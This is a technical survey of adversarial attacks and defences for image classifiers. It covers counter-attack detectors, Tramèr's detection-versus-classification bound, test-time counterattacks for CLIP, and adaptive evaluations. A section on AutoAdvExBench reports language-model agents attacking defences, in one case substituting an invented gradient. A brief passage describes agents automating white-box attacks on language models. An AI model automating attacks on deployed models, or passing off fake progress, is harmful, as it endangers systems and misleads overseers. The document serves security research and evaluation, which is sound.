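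The ranking of defences depended heavily on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack across a range of ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two. But the team found only one pair under ℓ∞ that changed order at budgets above the standard one, so most of the ℓ∞ changes probably happened at smaller budgets, where accuracy on clean images matters more.

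The choice of norm mattered at least as much. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞, the norm it was trained for, ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained for ℓ1 ranked in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th under ℓ∞. A high leaderboard rank is therefore good evidence of robustness only under the norm the leaderboard uses.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new one, because further passes can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the test stays the same. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack could lower it below the new defence's curve. This is most likely for defences that mask gradients, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge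 their pool of attacks doesn't evaluate faithfully. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive evaluation takes experts' time, which is one reason so many weak defences have gone unchallenged. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language-model agents could do it. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images, a budget and, optionally, the paper describing the defence. It must return altered images that fool the defence.

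The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. The researchers' agent worked in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations it got through each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model.

| Stage | Defences completed |
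|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterative attack | 11 |

Old software caused many of the failures. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Gradient masking caused others. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was unrelated to the defence. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never found the right fix. A human evaluator would use BPDA or averaging in these cases.

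The later version, published at the ICML conference (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones, and a combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the simplified defences as Opus 4, at 75%, but only 13% of the real ones. The simplified defences use the same ideas as published ones, so the lower success rates on real defences suggest that much of the difficulty lay in dealing with messy code.

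The highest possible score on the real defences is unknown, because some of them may work. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.1% of clean images correctly and 44.0% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under attack is just over half its clean accuracy, so it would not count as broken. Scores could also overstate the agents' ability, since some of the defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. This probably made little difference in the early tests, because giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not improve their results much.

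These scores come from models that are well over a year old, so agents may now do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly wrote, tested and improved white-box attacks on language models without human help. Their attacks beat more than 30 published methods, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. It did not test image classifiers, but the search is much closer to designing an adaptive attack than to running a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack. Agents broke more than a third of the real defences in 2025, so the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated already looks too strong.

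## Can attacking an image again show that it was already attacked?

A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so the altered image lies very close to the decision boundary. Suppose a clean image is 1.0 from the boundary and an attacker moves it 1.01, to a point 0.01 on the other side. Attacking the altered image now takes a perturbation of just over 0.01, while attacking the clean image takes just over 1.0. A defender can therefore attack every incoming image and treat an unusually small perturbation as a sign of tampering. An attack used this way is called a counter-attack.

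The test depends on how far past the boundary the first attack went. With a threshold of 0.1, the defender flags the altered image and accepts the clean one. But if the attacker continues to a point 0.8 beyond the boundary, the second perturbation is about 0.8, so the altered image passes the test. This requires a first perturbation of 1.8 instead of 1.01.

Worzyk and Kramer proposed the method in 2018, and Zhou and colleagues reinvented it in 2020. Worzyk and Kramer measured the size of the second perturbation, while Zhou and colleagues measured how much it changed the model's probabilities. Both groups detected attacks well in experiments, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that the attacks most strongly optimized for small perturbations were the easiest to detect. Neither group proved why these results hold.

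### Why a minimum-norm attack leaves a trace

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, supplied a proof for the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, and a journal version followed in 2023. The attack minimises the squared distance from the clean image plus a penalty, c times f. In the untargeted form,

$$f(x) = \max\Big(z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x),\; 0\Big)$$

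where t is the class that the model gives the clean image. The penalty is positive while the model still answers t, and zero once the answer has changed.

The proof assumes that the network uses ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, so its logits are linear within each of a finite number of regions. It also assumes that the penalty weight c is large enough. The steps must shrink towards zero so that the attack can converge, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the step sizes don't limit how far it can move. Rottmann and colleagues also rule out some coincidences, such as a border between two linear regions running exactly along the decision boundary. They expect these coincidences almost never to occur in trained networks.

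Under these assumptions, a successful attack converges to a point x* on the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary the penalty is zero, so the attack minimizes only the distance to the original image, and moving back towards the original always reduces that distance. The attack therefore can't converge beyond the boundary. If it crosses back to the original side, the penalty pushes it out again.

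In practice the attack stops after a finite number of steps, at an image x_k within a small distance ε of x*. The defender's counter-attack starts from x_k, with a penalty f₂ that is positive until the answer changes again. Rottmann and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps and a large enough penalty weight b, the counter-attack stays within 3ε of x*. The proof requires that every linear region within 3ε of x* also touches x*.

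The proof examines the shell between 2ε and 3ε from x* and shows that any step taken there brings the image closer to x*. At a point x in the shell, the gradient of the counter-attack's objective is

$$G = 2(x - x_k) + b\,g$$

where g is the gradient of f₂. A short step against G approaches x* if G·(x − x*) is positive, and both parts of G contribute to this. The first part pulls the image towards x_k. Since x_k is so close to x*, the directions from x to the two points differ by an angle whose cosine is at least 1/6, so this is also a pull towards x*. For the second part, f₂ is linear within a region and zero at x*, so g·(x − x*) equals f₂(x), which is positive until the counter-attack crosses the boundary. Small steps can't jump over the shell, so the image never gets out.

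The length of the second perturbation therefore has a limit, which Rottmann and colleagues state as

$$\|x_{k,j} - x_k\| \le 8\,\|x_k - x^*\|$$

where x_{k,j} is the image after j steps of the counter-attack. If the first attack stopped 0.001 from its limit, the counter-attack moves the image by at most 0.008.

The last part of the argument is statistical. AUROC, a common score for detectors, is the probability that a detector finds a random attacked image more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Here a smaller second perturbation is more suspicious, so

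$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(D_{\text{attacked}} < D_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where D is the size of the perturbation that the defender's attack needs. As the first attack runs longer, D shrinks towards zero for attacked images but stays the same for clean ones. Suppose 1% of clean images lie within 0.05 of the boundary. Once D is below 0.05 for every attacked image, the AUROC is at least 99%. The same reasoning applies to any smaller percentage, because a clean image has no chance of lying exactly on the boundary, so the AUROC tends to 100%.

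The result holds in the limit as the number of steps grows, so it doesn't establish how good the detector is after, say, 1,000 steps. It also assumes pixel values of unlimited precision. Saving an image rounds each value to the nearest 1/255, which typically moves the image about 0.001 towards or away from a flat boundary, in ℓ2 distance on the 0–1 scale. That is very little compared with the average of 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool a CIFAR-10 model. A more serious limitation is that the attacker decides how close to the boundary to stop. Rottmann and colleagues do not claim that their detector is impossible to bypass.

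### From two moons to ImageNet

They first tested the theorem on "two moons", a toy problem in which points on a plane form two interlocking crescents. A network with eight hidden units, trained on 2,000 points, classified 93.33% of 300 test points correctly. It was small enough that they could map its linear regions and check their assumptions. They attacked half of the test points and left the rest clean. The AUROC reached 100% as the first attack approached its maximum of 2,048 steps. Whenever that attack ended within ε of its limit, the counter-attack ended within 3ε, even at points where the condition on linear regions failed.

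On photographs they couldn't check the assumptions, so those tests show only whether the effect survives in practice. They ran 1,000 steps of each attack on 500 attacked and 500 clean ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 tests used 5,000 of each, or 1,000 of each for ℓ∞. A defender may not know which norm the attacker used, so they tried every combination of three norms:

| Counter-attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ0 attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack | ImageNet, ℓ0 attack | ImageNet, ℓ2 attack | ImageNet, ℓ∞ attack |
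|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 91.86% | 99.62% | 99.64% | 98.73% | 99.30% | 99.73% |
| ℓ2 | 91.25% | 99.13% | 99.17% | 95.82% | 96.04% | 96.75% |
| ℓ∞ | 89.23% | 96.81% | 96.29% | 96.31% | 94.55% | 95.61% |

These AUROCs are high even when the attack and counter-attack use different norms, though the theorem covers only the case where both use ℓ2. The ℓ0 counter-attack did best against every attack, but Rottmann and colleagues lean towards ℓ2, partly because it took the least computation. The ℓ0 attacks were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, possibly because they take coarse steps that change a few pixels as much as possible.

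The counter-attack also usually changed the classifier's answer back to the original class. When both attacks used the same norm, this happened for 99.5% to 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% to 100% of ImageNet images. The rate fell to 73.32% on CIFAR-10 when the first attack was targeted. An untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary, so the original class is usually just on the other side, while a targeted attack can stop near a boundary with a third class.

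All of these attacks used a confidence parameter κ of zero. Raising κ pushes the image further past the boundary, which is how an attacker would produce the 0.8 in the opening example. Rottmann and colleagues left attacks with a higher κ to future work.

### Counting steps instead of measuring distance

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, started from the same observation but measured how many steps a second attack needs. They first checked that attacked images are less robust than clean ones, using CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest perturbation that would change the model's prediction. The estimate averaged 0.385 on 100 clean CIFAR-10 images.

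| First attack on CIFAR-10 | Average CLEVER score | Clean score divided by attacked score | AUROC with BIM as the counter-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.2743 | 1.4 | 71.2% |
| BIM | 0.0329 | 11.7 | 86.4% |
| JSMA | 0.0128 | 30.1 | 95.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0005 | 770 | 99.8% |

The ratio of 770 is rough because its denominator is a score of 0.0005 ± 0.0002, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 550 to 1,280. The order is still clear, and the AUROCs follow it exactly. FGSM, the crudest attack, is the hardest for this detector to catch. It uses the full budget even when a smaller change would do, so it often pushes the image well past the boundary and leaves it almost as robust as a clean one.

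CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, too long for routine use. Counting an attack's steps is much faster and measures roughly the same thing. Zhao and colleagues tried eight attacks as counter-attacks and kept four: BIM, its ℓ2 version, JSMA, and a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. A step count was useless with FGSM because it always takes one step. Carlini–Wagner gave unstable results because it searches over penalty weights and may stop when the search stalls.

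The simpler of their two detectors needs only clean images for calibration. It records how many steps a counter-attack takes on each of them, then calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new image that needs n steps gets the score

$$z = \frac{n - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and the detector flags it if z is below −1.28, which would flag about 10% of clean images. If clean images take 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 20, the cut-off is about 34 steps. An image whose label changes after 10 steps has a score of −2.5. The other detector compares the step count with those of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and takes a majority vote of the 100 nearest. When it combined all four counter-attacks, its average accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet.

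Zhao and colleagues blame the poor FGSM result on the CIFAR-10 model, which classified only 80.3% of clean test images correctly. Many clean images were probably near a boundary too. On a second CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC rose to 89.9% for FGSM images but fell to 91.8% for Carlini–Wagner images, below the 99.0% for DeepFool images. The two models came from different earlier papers, each with its own attack settings, so we can't reliably tell from an attack's name how easy its images are to detect.

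### Images that are too hard to change

An attacker can avoid leaving an image too close to the boundary by pushing it further, but may then push it too far. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, based a detector on this dilemma. It treats an image as suspicious if attacking it again takes many steps, the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' rule.

They argue that natural images combine two properties that seem to conflict. A natural image is close to a decision boundary, since a few gradient steps are enough to give it a wrong label. Yet random noise hardly ever changes its label, so very few directions lead across that boundary. An ordinary adversarial example sits in a thin region of the wrong class, and random noise easily moves it out of that region. If the attacker moves it deeper into the wrong class to withstand noise, it ends up further from the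 boundary than a natural image would be.

The detector therefore runs two tests. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures how much the model's probabilities change. It also runs PGD on the image, once towards a chosen class and once towards any class other than the current one, and counts the steps until the label changes. It rejects the image if the noise changes the probabilities too much or if either PGD run takes too many steps. It caught at least 97.6% of attacked ImageNet images, with a 5% false alarm rate, when the attackers didn't know about the detector and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a 0–1 scale.

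The two rules for counting steps are compatible. An image that needs far fewer steps than usual has probably just crossed a boundary, and one that needs far more may have been pushed deep into the wrong class. An attacker who knows both rules has to make an image that needs a number of steps between these extremes, and the noise test makes that harder.

The method was less suited to CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and the small images lie relatively far from the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues advise using the detector only where both their assumptions hold.

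### Comparing gradient directions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, used the direction of a second attack instead of its length. Their detector compares three images: the incoming one, a copy with a slight random perturbation, and the most similar clean image from the predicted class. It takes one very small FGSM step from each image toward each of the model's four most likely classes, and records how each step changes the network's logits and last internal layer.

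Each change is a vector, and the detector measures the angle between vectors from different images. If a step moves two features of the incoming image by (3, 4) and those of its noisy copy by (4, 3), the cosine of the angle is 24/25, or 0.96, so the directions nearly agree. If the copy's features move by (−4, 3), the cosine is zero and the directions are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues found that the directions for clean images stayed similar after the random perturbation and were also similar to those for clean neighbours of the same class, while for attacked images usually neither was true. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, turns all the angles into a single score.

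This detector's average AUROC over five attacks was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. It was 99.6% for FGSM images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so the detector doesn't have the step counter's weakness against FGSM. In a test on CIFAR-10, using four target classes instead of only the most likely one raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 99.8%.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues' simpler detector, this one must be trained on attacked images, and it did worse on attacks it hadn't been trained on. For a DenseNet ImageNet classifier, its AUROC on Carlini–Wagner images was 91.0% when the detector was trained on them and 83.7% when it was trained only on FGSM images. Wu and colleagues give intuitive reasons why the directions should differ, but no theorem like the one for the minimum-norm attack.

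### Running cost and false alarms

A counter-attack detector has to examine every image, and almost all of them may be clean. Yu and colleagues' detector took about five seconds for each clean ImageNet image, 4.5 of them on the untargeted PGD run. Rottmann and colleagues' counter-attack ran for 1,000 steps. Wu and colleagues' method needs far less computation, with 12 gradients for the three images and four classes.

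Counting steps takes a moderate number of model queries on small images and few on large ones. With BIM as the counter-attack, Zhao and colleagues' detector needed an average of 65 queries for a clean CIFAR-10 image and 14 for an attacked one. On ImageNet, it needed about four for a clean image and one for an attacked one. They point out that the counter-attack could stop as soon as an image has kept its label for enough steps to count as clean. The ImageNet figures also show how easily clean images change label, which leaves a very small gap between clean and attacked images for the detector to use.

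False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time when attacks are rare. One CIFAR-10 test of Rottmann and colleagues' detector used ℓ2 attacks both to alter the images and to detect the alteration. The detector caught 4,817 of 5,000 attacked images (96.3%) and wrongly flagged 208 of 5,000 clean ones (4.2%). Nearly 96% of the alarms were correct because half of the images had been attacked.

Suppose instead that only one image in 1,000 has been attacked. Among 100,000 images, the detector catches about 96 of the 100 attacked ones but also flags about 4,156 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 96 of its 4,252 alarms, or about one in 44, are then correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, or roughly five of the 5,000 clean images in the test. An AUROC of 99.13% does not reflect this problem, because AUROC does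 not depend on how common attacks are.

The thresholds in the other tests would produce even more false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' BIM counter-attack caught 95.2% of attacked ImageNet images but also flagged 10.4% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, about one alarm in 110 would be correct. A defender might accept this if an alarm only makes a camera take a second picture, but probably not if a person has to inspect every flagged image.

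### When the attacker knows about the detector

Many published detectors have failed adaptive evaluations, and *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) still describes most detectors as failing either in white-box tests or on unfamiliar types of attack. The papers introducing the three newer detectors here report their own adaptive tests, with mixed results.

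Wu and colleagues ran PGD with a loss that rewarded both a wrong answer and consistent gradient directions. On 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, their detector's AUROC fell to between 62.5% and 64.1%, not far above guessing. The detector still made the attacker's task harder, since the attack's success rate against the classifier dropped to between 53.5% and 60.3%.

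To attack their own detector, Yu and colleagues needed a substitute for the step count, which is a whole number and so has no useful gradient. Their attack simulated a single step of the defender's PGD run and used a loss that improved as this step came closer to changing the label. It also favored images that withstood random noise. On 1,000 ImageNet images, again with a budget of 0.1, the detector caught at least 49% of attacked images in every setting they tried, with 20% false alarms. Flagging images at random with the same false alarm rate would have caught 20%.

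As intended, attacks that were better at evading one test were more likely to be caught by the other. When PGD took small steps, the noise test caught 58.5% of the attacked images and the targeted step count caught 20.5%. With steps ten times as large, the attack produced images that withstood noise better, and the figures became 6.6% and 72.4%. This is good evidence that the attacker faces a trade-off, at least with this loss, though a better attack might be more successful at evading both tests.

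Zhao and colleagues report much better results, but they tested against a weaker kind of attack. They considered adding the step count to the attacker's loss and dismissed the idea as infeasible because the count has no gradient. Yu and colleagues had got around this problem two years earlier by simulating a step. An attacker could presumably reverse that part of the loss, so that the first step becomes less likely to change the image's classification rather than more likely.

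They did test Carlini–Wagner with a positive κ, a case that Rottmann and colleagues left open. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps that the counter-attack needed from 1 to 43, while the average ℓ2 perturbation grew only from 1.71 to 2.53. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the steps from 1.4 to 24.5 and doubled the perturbation from 0.41 to 0.82. These results confirm that the trace of a minimum-norm attack fades as the attacker goes further past the boundary.

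Even so, the MNIST detector caught every attacked image up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20, the highest value tested. The step count rose by about five for each unit of κ, so at larger values more images would probably have evaded the detector. Zhao and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, which flags images it reproduces badly. The autoencoder caught the heavily altered images, and no attack succeeded against the combination.

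On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues combined the detector with adversarial training. The attack fooled the trained model on 72% of images at κ = 0, but the detector caught all of these. Higher values of κ required perturbations beyond the ℓ2 limit of 1.6, and the success rate against the combined defences never exceeded 3%. The defences complemented each other well in this test, since adversarial training stopped attacks with large margins and the detector caught those with small ones. But neither the MNIST nor the CIFAR-10 attack included the detector in its loss, so the low success rates are weak evidence that the combined defences would resist an attack designed for them. Zhao and colleagues also give no result for the detector alone on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model under this attack.

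### Detection implies classification at half the distance

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that the difference in difficulty between detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly is smaller than it appears. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier. He calls a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε.

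Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 for any image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has changed a picture of a dog by at most 4/255. The search covers every image within 4/255 of the changed picture, so it includes the original, which the detector accepts. Any other image it finds is at most 8/255 from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is always "dog". The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

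The search may take far too long to be practical, so the theorem doesn't turn a detector into a useful classifier. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector supposedly kept 75% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that size, 1.45. The best known classifier had 30%.

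Such a claim could still be true if unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr knows of no way to use the extra time, and existing evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of training data. More likely, the attacks in those papers were too weak, since most didn't adapt to the detector. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

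The same check casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' perfect score on MNIST, where they allowed ℓ2 perturbations of up to 8.4. Tramèr notes that 8.9 is much more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. For many digits, a perturbation of 8.4 is probably enough to turn the image into a real example of another class, which no detector should flag. The attack they used failed to exploit this, so its success rate of zero mainly shows that the attack was weak.

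Tramèr also proved the reverse, using a counter-attack as the detector. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the detector searches within ε/2 of each incoming image for a different label. It rejects the image if it finds one and otherwise accepts the classifier's answer. An attacker who has moved an image by up to ε can't get a wrong answer accepted, because a point halfway between the altered image and the original is within ε/2 of both. The robust classifier labels that point correctly, so the search finds a change of label. Marro's 2022 thesis, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, proposes a similar defence that estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary, and proves that this defence can guarantee detection under specific assumptions.

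The guarantee's usefulness depends on how robust the classifier is. A clean image passes only if no image within ε/2 of it gets a different label, so the detector's accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's robust accuracy at that distance. Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified almost no images correctly. With that network, a detector whose counter-attack was thorough enough to guarantee detection at 16/255 would therefore reject or mislabel nearly all clean images. Their adversarially trained network, with 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, would do better, but the detector would still reject or mislabel more than half of them. Practical detectors avoid this by using much smaller thresholds, so they catch attacks that stop just past the decision boundary but can miss those that go further.

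## Can a defender's own perturbation restore the right answer?

After a minimum-norm attack, a counter-attack usually restores the original class, which lies just across the decision boundary. PGD images are harder to correct because PGD can push them well past that boundary. The defender also doesn't know the correct label or which images were attacked.

The simplest substitute for the true label is the model's current answer, which the defender can attack as if it were correct. Wu, Pan and colleagues tried this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021). PGD changed the network's answer on 2,908 of the 8,492 test images it had classified correctly. A second attack, aimed at the current answers, returned 1,928 of those images to the correct class, but it also changed 2,551 of the 5,584 answers that were still right. Applying it to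 every image would have lowered accuracy on the 8,492 attacked images from 66% to 58%.

### Attacking every class at once

Wu and colleagues' own method, Hedge Defense, treats every class as the label at the same time. For an incoming image x′ and K classes, it looks for the perturbation δ that gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_d}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(x' + \delta,\, k)$$

where L is cross-entropy and ε_d is the defender's budget. It starts at a random point within 8/255 of the image on the 0–1 scale, takes 20 PGD steps of 4/255, and classifies the result.

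The sum is smallest when all classes are equally probable. For three classes, it is about 3.35 when the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, and about 4.83 when they are 80%, 10% and 10%. Hedge Defense therefore favours confident answers, but nothing in the formula favours the correct class.

Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to adversarial training, which they say makes the loss for the correct class change slowly around each image, while the loss for a wrong class stays steep. Attacking all classes equally should then lower the wrong class's score most. In their one-dimensional linear example, the correct class has the score x − 1.8 and the wrong one has −5x, so the boundary is at x = 0.3. An attacker moves an image from 1.2 to 0.2, where the wrong class scores −1.0 and the correct class −1.6. The defender then lowers the sum of the scores, −4x − 1.8, by raising x. A move of 1 returns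 the image to 1.2, where the correct class has the higher score.

This linear model uses raw scores, and cross-entropy behaves differently. With two classes, the summed cross-entropy is lowest exactly at the boundary, so a small step that increases it from the wrong side would move the image further into the wrong class. Hedge Defense usually handles more than two classes, and its random start and large steps can carry the image across a boundary, but the linear model doesn't explain why the defense would work on a real network.

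Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.2% to 72.7% on the best CIFAR-10 network tested, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 90.6%. On ImageNet, accuracy under 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 rose from 33.2% to 38.5%. The method depends on adversarial training, as the explanation predicts. With the defense, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network stayed at 0% under PGD and reached only 1.25% under AutoAttack.

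Accuracy rose less, from 66.2% to 68.6%, when an image counted as correct only if all nine attacks failed on it. Much of the 6.5-point gain under AutoAttack therefore came from weaknesses in particular attacks. For example, random noise alone raised accuracy against FAB from 66.7% to 78.8%.

*An Eye for an Eye* (Hong, Hong and Kong, 2022) deals with the missing label by computing a separate gradient for each possible class. It gives the image and all the gradients to a second network trained to repair attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this raised a classifier's accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 87.0%, with 94.4% accuracy on clean images. The attack targeted the classifier without the repair network. The method needs ten gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and would need 1,000 on ImageNet.

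### Moving an image away from its own embedding

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text that classifies a picture by finding the closest match among descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced a counter-attack for it in March 2025 that needs neither a label nor an adversarially trained model. Their test-time counterattack, or TTC, works as follows:

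1. CLIP's image encoder turns the incoming image x into an embedding, f(x), a list of numbers that represents its content. This embedding is the anchor.
2. The defender adds random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖, where n is the noise.
3. If τ is at least 0.2, the defender treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy copy.
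4. If τ is lower, the defender takes two PGD steps that increase ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, keeping δ within 4/255.
5. The defender averages the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, adds the result to the image and classifies it.

The noise also gives PGD a direction to follow, because the distance from the anchor is zero at the image itself, and so is its gradient. The objective doesn't refer to any class. Xing and colleagues reason that an attack has moved the embedding to a bad place, so moving it away from there should help. Moving a clean image's embedding away from where it started would do harm, so they added the rule in step 3.

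That rule depends on "false stability", the paper's term for its finding that small amounts of noise moved the embeddings of PGD images less than those of clean images. The paper's explanation is that PGD has already moved the image along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, and random noise has little effect in those directions. This explanation is incomplete, because random noise added to a clean image also has only a small component in any given direction.

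The table gives average accuracy on 16 datasets. The attacker ran ten PGD steps on CLIP without knowing about any defence.

| Defence | Clean images | Attack budget 1/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Combining nine flipped or cropped copies | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

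Against the weaker attack, flipping and cropping achieved most of TTC's gain without gradients, though the results varied more between runs. TTC had a clearer advantage against the stronger attack, but it used five steps instead of two, which lowered its average clean accuracy to 56.0%. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. A defender who doesn't know the attack's strength can't choose the number of steps to suit it, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three.

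### A second view and a graded response

Kim and Um reported in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (June 2026) that TTC performed poorly against a longer attack of 100 PGD steps with a budget of 4/255. Their replacement, MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack), makes a second version of the image by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling it, sometimes with added blur, noise or colour changes. It counter-attacks both versions with four steps and a budget of 8/255, then averages CLIP's scores for them.

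MAC also replaces TTC's all-or-nothing rule. It applies another random alteration of the same kind to each version and measures the relative movement of the embedding, d. It then multiplies the counter-attack perturbation by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - 0.7)/0.01}}$$

The weight is 0.88 when d = 0.72 and 0.12 when d = 0.68. This rule is the opposite of TTC's, since a large movement indicates an attack. Kim and Um found that d rose steadily with the strength of the attack on all 20 of their datasets, while TTC's measure rose on some and fell on others.

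| Average over ten datasets | Clean images | 100-step PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 56.6% | 6.8% |
| MAC | 58.7% | 45.2% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the new measure. Using TTC's noise measure in MAC instead reduced accuracy under attack by 37.7 points, while using several versions of the image rather than one added only about five. With TTC's smaller budget of 4/255, MAC still reached 33.7%. Without geometric changes, accuracy fell to 6.0%.

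TTC did far better against a Carlini–Wagner attack than against the earlier attack, though its 42.3% accuracy was below MAC's 47.5%. The Carlini–Wagner attack used κ = 0, so it stopped close to the decision boundary.

### Extra passes for every image

An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass per image. Hedge Defense needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes, and in one test it took 46 times as long as the classifier alone. TTC needs about four forward and two backward passes for an image it counter-attacks, and two forward passes for one it treats as clean. MAC needs about 14 forward and eight backward passes for every image, because it computes the perturbation before scaling it down.

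Kim and Um measured 0.06 seconds per image for CLIP alone, 0.08 for TTC and 0.14 for MAC, using one A100 GPU and batches of 128 images. Memory use per image was 0.18 GB for CLIP alone, 0.25 GB for TTC and 0.27 GB for MAC. The slowdown is much smaller than expected from the number of passes, perhaps because the times include fixed costs such as loading images. A defence that adjusts CLIP's text prompts separately for each image took 6.73 seconds.

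### When the attacker knows about the defence

All the gains so far were measured against attacks on the model without its defence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine test-time defences with full knowledge of how they worked. Seven of them alter the incoming image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

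| Defence | What its steps aim for | Originally reported | New attack | Same model without defence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | higher loss for all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary | more confidence in the current answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | an image that a detector considers clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
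| Reversal with natural supervision | similar features in altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Self-supervised purification | the same answer for altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Manifold transformation | an image that a detector considers clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Adaptive denoising | a more typical image | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

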